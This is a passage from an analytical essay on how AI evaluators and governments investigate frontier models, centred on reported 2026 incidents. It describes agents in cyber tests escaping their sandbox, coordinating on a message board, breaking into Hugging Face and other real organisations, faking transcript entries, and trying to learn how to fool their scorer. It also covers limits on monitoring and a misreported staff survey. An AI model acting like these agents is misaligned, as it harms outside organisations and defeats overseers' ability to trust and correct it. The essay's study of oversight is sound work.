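The formula also assumes that the runs were independent, which they weren't, so the real uncertainty is wider than the interval. One agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used. In the most extreme case, eight of the nine Mythos runs would have gone wrong only because of what the first had left, and just 2 of the 122 runs (1.6%) would have gone wrong by themselves.

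The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. It's unclear how far the agents understood that their actions were real and not part of a test.

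The result shows that such behaviour was possible under these conditions, which is closer to a hazard assessment than a risk assessment. It doesn't mean that Mythos 5 would attack strangers in a fifth of ordinary conversations, or that 8.2% of AI agents are dangerous. AISI could learn more by repeating the challenge in a sealed network, with the filters on in some runs and off in others, and resetting the environment between runs. About 200 runs under each condition would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 2%.

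AISI's precautions were weak. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the system. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had created some of the danger it was studying. It has promised to limit internet access, monitor agents while they work and check past evaluations for similar behaviour. It also plans to have METR review the incident, which matters because AISI would otherwise be investigating itself.

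AISI risked annoying two developers whose cooperation it needs when it published. The risk was probably modest, because both had already disclosed incidents of their own and AISI took part of the blame. A finding that gave a developer reason to delay a profitable launch would be a harder test of AISI's willingness to publish.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are a better test of political influence, because Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate those models for censorship and for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points" (quoted in Khanna's 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary).

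That autumn CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, and the American models solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) reports that CAISI also found DeepSeek behind in cost, security and adoption, and that its report described Chinese models as "adversary AI".

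The results may all be correct, but a neutral assessor wouldn't call what it was testing an adversary. Adoption is also an odd measure for a security evaluation. Wide adoption of a flawed model matters, but American companies can also use adoption figures to see how well their competitors are selling, and CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American business.

Some of CAISI's later findings look less partisan. NIST reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is heavily censored in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. It also reports that the model improves on earlier open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An assessor that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have had good reason to omit these findings.

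In April 2026 CAISI estimated that another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). Outsiders with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the public benchmarks, much as Gujarat's engineering colleges repeated pollution readings. If they kept finding smaller gaps than CAISI did on the same tests, that would be good evidence of bias. Matching results would support CAISI's measurements but not its choice of what to measure.

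CAISI's defenders mostly stress how useful its work is. The Republican senator Ted Budd, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), says its findings on DeepSeek's security flaws help businesses avoid unsafe models and that leading American developers trust its experts. This is a fair defence of publishing the reports, but the White House may still have chosen the subject for political reasons. Khanna, a Democrat, wants CAISI to study Chinese propaganda more. Support from both parties makes it less likely that the reports served only the president's interests. But both parties also want the United States to stay ahead of China, so they might not object to a bias in that direction.

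### The halt to publication

Budd was writing because CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI models. Officials told it in June 2026 to pause them while the government carried out Trump's new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. CAISI could keep testing models privately. The order told the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, one of the two, decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

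A lab can reasonably withhold dangerous details about hacking while publishing other information about it. The Canadian institute in AISI's international network recommends that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive test data and ways around safeguards. AISI would have found it hard to publish its incident report under a complete ban on disclosing information about hacking.

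The halt was only partial. In July CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 and found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Khanna cites reports that CAISI no longer publishes its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content, which the Action Plan had asked for.

Selective publication can mislead people even if every report is accurate. Suppose a lab tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds a serious flaw in four of each. If officials let it publish only the Chinese results, the public learns of four seriously flawed Chinese models and no American ones. The Kimi K3 case alone doesn't show that officials are doing this. Officials could make the suspicion easier to check by publicly listing every model CAISI has tested, with a reason for each missing report.

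The public has been getting less information about CAISI. It removed the details of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, according to Quartz (2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could change or soften the findings to please industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen. An informal arrangement makes it especially hard for outsiders to learn who asked for a change.

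The White House now also has a body, the Super Intelligence Force, to examine both AI's risks and its opportunities. Trump announced it on 4 October, and it is to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The director of national intelligence leads it with three other officials, who report to the president and his chief of staff (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI, so it is unlikely to conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits, whatever CAISI finds.

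### Separate bodies for risks and benefits

Britain assigns work on AI's risks and benefits to different organisations. AISI studies the risks, and the new AI Biosecurity Lab will develop beneficial uses, starting with earlier outbreak detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The government announced the lab on 24 October in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

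The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent nonprofit, but it will rely on developers far more than AISI seems to. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. If both companies deliver in full, developers will provide two-thirds of the resources.

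Contributions in kind are less flexible than money. If the AI Biosecurity Lab found that a rival's model designed better vaccines, it couldn't spend OpenAI's credits on that model. The credits may also cost the companies much less than their face value. Who provides the computing matters little if the only aim is to develop a vaccine, since patients benefit either way. It would matter more if the government later used the lab's results to estimate AI's benefits, because researchers who had mostly used two companies' models could say little about the alternatives.

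The division also leaves nobody with a clear duty to study how the risks and benefits affect each other. Suppose a new filter halves the number of people who get dangerous biological help from a model but delays a vaccine by two months because it blocks legitimate questions. AISI would count the reduction in misuse, and the AI Biosecurity Lab would notice the delay. Somebody would still have to estimate how many attacks the filter prevents and how many people die during the delay, then compare the two. The organisations could at least agree to test each proposed safeguard on both dangerous requests and real vaccine research.

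New York's centre at Binghamton might find it easier to weigh AI's risks against its benefits because it works on both. It can also use Empire AI, the state's $500 million computing partnership with public and private backers, according to Engadget. AISI and CAISI can test some unreleased models with the safeguards off, but the New York centre will mostly have the same access to closed models as customers do. That is suitable for assessing the risks of a finished product, but the results may come too late to influence its release.

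The centre could test open-weight models more thoroughly, because its scientists can download them and remove the safeguards themselves. It would then know more about DeepSeek's models than about the closed American ones that many New Yorkers use. But a developer that never gave the centre early access couldn't threaten to withdraw it, so the centre would have less to lose than AISI or CAISI if it published a finding that a popular model is dangerous or that its medical benefits are exaggerated.

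## The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Like AISI, OpenAI could have ended up investigating itself. It ran the agents, held nearly all the records and had a lot to lose from a damning report. It gave outside investigators access anyway, on terms it largely set.

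### From the first warnings to the reports

According to OpenAI's technical report, the first signs of trouble came in May, when agents in training began leaving one another notes on an internal service. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to that service. Staff traced a security alert the next day to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, but the responders on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

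| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents that should have been working alone set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved, tells Hugging Face and begins to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
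| 29 July | METR and Redwood Research agree terms with OpenAI for an investigation |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

Hugging Face had therefore locked the agents out a week before OpenAI realised whose they were.

### What the outsiders saw

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They wrote a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In an update of 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was also working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done.

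As usual, METR took no fee but accepted free use of the company's models, in this case worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. The records included more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The three investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. To estimate how much was missing, they picked random messages from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, found that roughly 30% could be traced, and invited the investigators back to see nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search. With these, they could trace 99 of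 100 messages. An evaluation lab could use the same check on any developer that supplies the records for its own investigation. The check is imperfect because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board, and made that copy after agents had gained enough access to alter the board.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives the starting date as 7 July, which is close in practice because nearly all the transcripts date from then or later. METR couldn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It had no access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had locked that model away. It also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

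The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that its AI assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. It didn't notice them lying but isn't confident that it would have. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that agents had faked, although all the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests.

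OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The private version of METR's report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotes in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR admits that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

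### Five questions about the attack

| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Agents escaped a test, coordinated and broke into Hugging Face | The same, with about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack | Agreed |
| What caused it? | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents and bad habits from training | Impossible tasks and contact between agents; they couldn't study training | Disputed |
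| What were the agents trying to do? | Find solutions to their tasks | Mainly learn how the test would score them | Disputed |
| How severe was it? | Agents ran code on 41 servers and took four private code repositories | They didn't assess the damage | Unknown beyond the reported damage |
| What does it imply about other systems? | An "outlier scenario", but with lessons for the whole industry | They didn't study whether it was part of a pattern | Unknown |

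The two accounts of the attack aren't fully independent, because METR relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details, and OpenAI used METR's work in its own report.

The two reports differ most on motive. In ExploitGym, an agent proves it has broken into a program by submitting a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI concluded that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face had given Fortune (2026) a similar account in July, adding that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

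METR found that agents took hours to work out how to produce the flags, and had done so days before the attack. They didn't submit them because they expected a scoring program to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. But OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. METR infers that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

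An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time supports METR's reading, though not overwhelmingly. It found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully and thinks the two motives were often hard to separate. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what drives a model's behaviour. Still, METR's reading better explains why agents that already had the flags kept going.

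The difference matters for safety. If agents are only trying to get the answers, developers can hide the answers better. But that won't help much if agents are trying to fool whoever is judging them, and the same motive could lead them to tamper with other kinds of oversight.

OpenAI and METR also disagree about whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI writes that the group "successfully completed its objectives", which is true if the objective was to break into Hugging Face. METR thinks the agents' real aim was to find a general way to fool the scorer, and it found no sign that they ever did.

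OpenAI reports that the attack didn't affect its customers' data. METR didn't study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what someone worried about catastrophe most wants to know.

### Whether the test was to blame

A sceptic could say that OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, switched off its usual safeguards and left a way out, so the attack reveals a badly designed test and not a dangerous model. There is good evidence for part of this. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

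$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely as any other to come up there. OpenAI also found in early experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products made agents at least 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have repeated that experiment.

The design of the test gave the agents a reason to look for a way out, but it doesn't explain why so many carried on. METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued because the "task [was] impossible, peers doing it". More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. METR describes one that refused entirely, and found none that tried to alert a human. OpenAI concluded that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and breaking out of bounds, and that both became more common during training.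 The agents' training therefore probably affected what they were willing to do when they found a way out.

Others put more of the blame on OpenAI's staff and procedures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI had failed to act on earlier breakouts. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, better monitoring might have prevented the attack even with the same models and test. These explanations are compatible, so an investigation that had to name a single cause would be incomplete.

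### Anthropic's incidents and METR's second inquiry

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began checking on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and found three incidents the next day. Its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed.

Anthropic first blamed its testing setup and oversight, according to CyberScoop. The exercises, which the company Irregular built, had internet access by mistake. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and also criticised the models themselves for "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

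The configuration explanation fits the January incident better than the attack on Hugging Face. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to quit, but couldn't. It then attacked an outsider's machine that it apparently took for part of the exercise. It considered the possibility that the machine belonged to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, often recognised that Hugging Face was off limits.

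Anthropic then hired METR to investigate all four incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR would see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. These terms are broader than OpenAI's and closer to what METR had proposed in July. According to The Decoder, investigators under that proposal would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work.

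METR doesn't seem to have published any findings from this inquiry yet. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

### The espionage claim of 2025

Outsiders had far less evidence to examine in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded with a few. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, according to Anthropic.

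Several security researchers doubted the report. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as internet addresses that other defenders can look for in their own systems.

Anthropic corrected its claim that the attackers made thousands of requests per second. It had meant thousands of requests, often several per second. In its report, Anthropic had already acknowledged that Claude exaggerated its successes and sometimes made them up, and said that it had notified victims and the authorities. None of this let outsiders check the 80% to 90% figure.

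Even the missing traces would have shown only that an attack took place. Measuring how much of it the AI did would require Anthropic's logs and a rule for counting its contribution. Anthropic said people stepped in at only four to six important points in each attack. If an attack takes a thousand steps and a person makes six decisions while the AI does the rest, the AI has done 99.4% of the steps, but the attack might have failed without those six decisions. Anthropic and its critics could therefore have agreed on every event and still disagreed about how autonomous the attack was.

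### The party system

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a standard way to use a company's knowledge without letting it judge itself. After a plane crash, the board invites organisations with useful expertise, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to become parties to the investigation. Their engineers join working groups, supervised by the board's staff, that examine the wreckage and records. The parties can submit their own theory of the crash, which the board normally makes public. But the board alone analyses the evidence and writes the finding of probable cause. It also decides what to investigate and can subpoena records.

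OpenAI helped establish the facts, as a party would. But it also set the dates and the questions, controlled what METR could publish, and wrote its own conclusion about the cause. Under a party system, Hugging Face could also have contributed its logs, and a public board would have decided between the two accounts of motive.

Cynthia Lebow and colleagues at RAND warned in *Safety in the Skies* (2000) that the board relied heavily on parties for expertise, although those parties often faced lawsuits over the same crash. A manufacturer knows its product best, so it can steer investigators towards some explanations over others. Victims' families, lawyers and insurers can't be parties, so the people with the strongest reason to challenge the manufacturer don't take part in the investigation.

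The board's main sanction also has a drawback, because excluding a company from an investigation means losing its help. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, after Tesla released information without permission. Tesla said it had withdrawn. The board still reached a finding two years later, blaming Autopilot's limitations and the driver's distraction. An AI board might find it harder to work without the developer, since a model's behaviour is harder to reconstruct from outside than a car's.

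Speed would be another problem. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month but takes a year or more to determine the cause. METR and Redwood took four weeks, partly because they left out the hardest questions.

### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

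OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' link to the attack the day after finding it, so neither deadline would have made much difference. The attack may not count as a critical incident under California's law. Most of the law's definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their transcripts, but mostly to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI could argue that this doesn't qualify.

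A legal duty to disclose matters more when a developer would prefer to stay quiet. A Reuters report in The Straits Times describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose the case until Reuters reported it. That case might also fall outside California's definition.

Both deadlines start only once the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, and a company that never reviewed its old tests would have had nothing to report. California also keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries. Neither law creates an investigator with the NTSB's powers, so an evaluation lab would still depend on developers for the evidence to explain an incident.

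### How much one incident should change a risk estimate

The bare fact that an incident happened is weak evidence, because developers run so many tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six affected ones, or about one in 23,500. Even if a model misbehaved in only one run in 100,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in that many runs would be

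$$1-(1-0.00001)^{141{,}006} \approx 76\%.$$

A model that misbehaved a hundred times as often would almost certainly be caught too, so one case is little help in telling a common problem from a rare one. Although 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, they were reading one another's messages, so they are much closer to one piece of evidence than to 700.

What the agents did, and why, is better evidence. Let $T$ be the claim that the most capable agents generally ignore limits they understand when a task gets hard. Suppose a sceptic gives $T$ a probability of 10%. If METR is right about the agents' reasoning, assume that the attack was six times as likely if $T$ is true as if it's false. If the unusual test explains everything, assume that the attack was equally likely either way. After reading both reports, the sceptic is 70% confident in METR's account. The new probability is

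$$P(T) = 0.7\times\frac{6\times0.1}{6\times0.1+1\times0.9}+0.3\times0.1 = 31\%.$$

If we assume a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade when $T$ is true and a 0.5% chance when it's false, the sceptic's risk estimate rises from 0.95% to about 1.9%. Someone who started with a 60% probability for $T$ would end at 81%, and their risk estimate would rise from 3.2% to about 4.1%.

All these inputs are invented, and the results depend heavily on the factor of six. With a factor of two, the sceptic would end up at only about 16% for $T$ and a 1.2% risk. A fuller investigation could help people agree on the factor, for example by rerunning the test with solvable tasks or with agents that can't communicate. With the original numbers, the sceptic's risk estimate would rise to 2.3% if the investigation confirmed METR's account, and return to 0.95% if it showed that the test explained everything.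 In both cases, the other person's estimate would be 2.25 percentage points higher than the sceptic's, the same gap as before the attack.

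## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI to work out why its agents attacked Hugging Face, and they had to ask for records that turned out to be missing. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to internal data, models and staff, so it has a better chance of noticing such gaps. In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators on roughly these terms. The agreements they reached over the next two months differ a good deal in what the evaluators can see and publish.

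### From the pledges to the agreements

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge on 12 September, in an essay calling on developers to slow down. He wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI agreed days later that the evaluators should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

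At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump calls "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the one-page accord has no rules on how to do it, so a developer could satisfy that measure with almost any outside review.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter that September. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. All three conditions are meant to limit a developer's power over its evaluators.

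Reuters' unnamed sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic said the sources' description didn't fit all its discussions. It said it would let evaluators it already knew control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

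Both sides' accounts may be accurate. Even without approving a report, a developer that decides which facts in it are confidential can remove nearly everything the public didn't already know.

### What each agreement allows

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The two had not yet settled what Faculty could see or report. METR got much clearer terms on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits.

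Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report.

OpenAI tried the idea with METR and Redwood in the summer, then signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms on his site, thezvi.

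| Arrangement | Staff and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Not announced | Model tests, simulated attacks and model behaviour | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators |
| METR's study of Anthropic's pace | 11 weeks | How far AI speeds up AI research | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto, and narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
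| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | One system for monitoring AI agents | A broad summary, with redactions they couldn't disclose |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Two reports, with limits on the evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings after redaction |
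| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's tests of trained models | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The developer chose the evaluator in each of these arrangements, so none used the random assignment that helped make Gujarat's auditors honest. Anthropic does have a rule against evaluators who own its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

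METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It could therefore survive financially if a developer turned against it, but it would lose access that donors can't replace. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, even if nobody says so, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

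Neither developer seems to have published what it pays the other evaluators, if anything. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Helping OpenAI find faults during training could make its models safer. But if Goodfire later evaluated one of those models, it would partly be judging its own work.

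The evaluators' scope is also limited. METR can choose what to investigate within one reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, in which a model is trained by being rewarded for success. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four evaluators is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest in early 2027, when it plans to study how test results affect decisions to release a model.

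A narrow question can be useful because a small team can answer it properly in six weeks. METR's broader mandate at Anthropic may be too much for six people. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them. Employee-level access also gives the six researchers so many documents that they will have to leave most of them unread. METR also lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have and relies only on Anthropic's agreement.

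### Talking to OpenAI's employees

Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for, so restrictions on talking to them can limit an investigation even when the written records are open. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

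Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an unapproved employee can't quietly report a problem to Apollo.

Suppose 40 employees work on a system and four of them know about a serious fault. If Apollo could choose ten of the 40 at random, the chance that it would reach at least one of the four would be

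$$1-\frac{30\times29\times28\times27}{40\times39\times38\times37}\approx 70\%.$$

If OpenAI chooses the ten, the chance could be zero even if OpenAI isn't hiding anything, because it might pick the people who know the system's official design best.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an employee might mention that a monitoring tool was off for two weeks in spring. Apollo could publish this if the logs confirmed it. But it can see only the models and periods it has agreed on with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), so it might not have access to the logs from spring. It would then need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it couldn't report what the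 employee had said.

Such a rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong, and a rumour in a published report could do real damage. An evaluation lab could instead publish the claim as unconfirmed, next to the developer's reply.

OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". But it had already dismissed three safety employees closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues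 why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI said, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that it dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether this justified the dismissals. An outsider can't judge that without knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share. Either way, an employee who talks to Apollo now has to wonder whether OpenAI will later decide that the conversation went too far. The protection from retaliation that the open letter demands would help only if it covered employees as well as evaluators.

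### The missing answer in Anthropic's survey

METR's earlier work with Anthropic, done under older terms, shows how much difference private evidence can make. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that they could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

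Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and said that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR learned from private correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which nobody could have discovered from the public report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) says that Anthropic should have reported 15 negative answers and one missing answer.

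One missing answer doesn't change the estimate of risk much. The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest probability an employee could select was "<50% chance". The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees thought the probability was 45% or 1%. METR also worried that the survey's title and framing might nudge people towards answers that implied low risk.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a key field of research. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Readers would not have learned this if METR had reported only whether it agreed with the conclusion.

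Anthropic had the power to veto the whole review or redact parts of it, but did neither. METR was also free to tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. An evaluation lab could get much the same protection against a veto by announcing each assessment when it starts, which is easy to do.

### Twice the pace, with most of the best evidence removed

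METR also complained in May that Anthropic had considered only whether AI could fully automate research, although AI might speed up research dramatically with people still in charge. From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated this possibility at Anthropic in a study separate from its new embedded role. It had access to test scores for unreleased models, computing records and training data, and conducted about 15 interviews with staff.

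METR's report of 5 November concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain of its overall estimate. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and its team members disagreed.

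METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, that means it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. Employees gave much higher figures. Those using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express reports. METR considered such answers very weak evidence, but they don't necessarily contradict its estimate. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole goes twice as fast when

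$$(1-f)+\frac{f}{12}=\frac12,$$

which gives an $f$ of about 55%. The other 45% might be waiting for experiments to finish.

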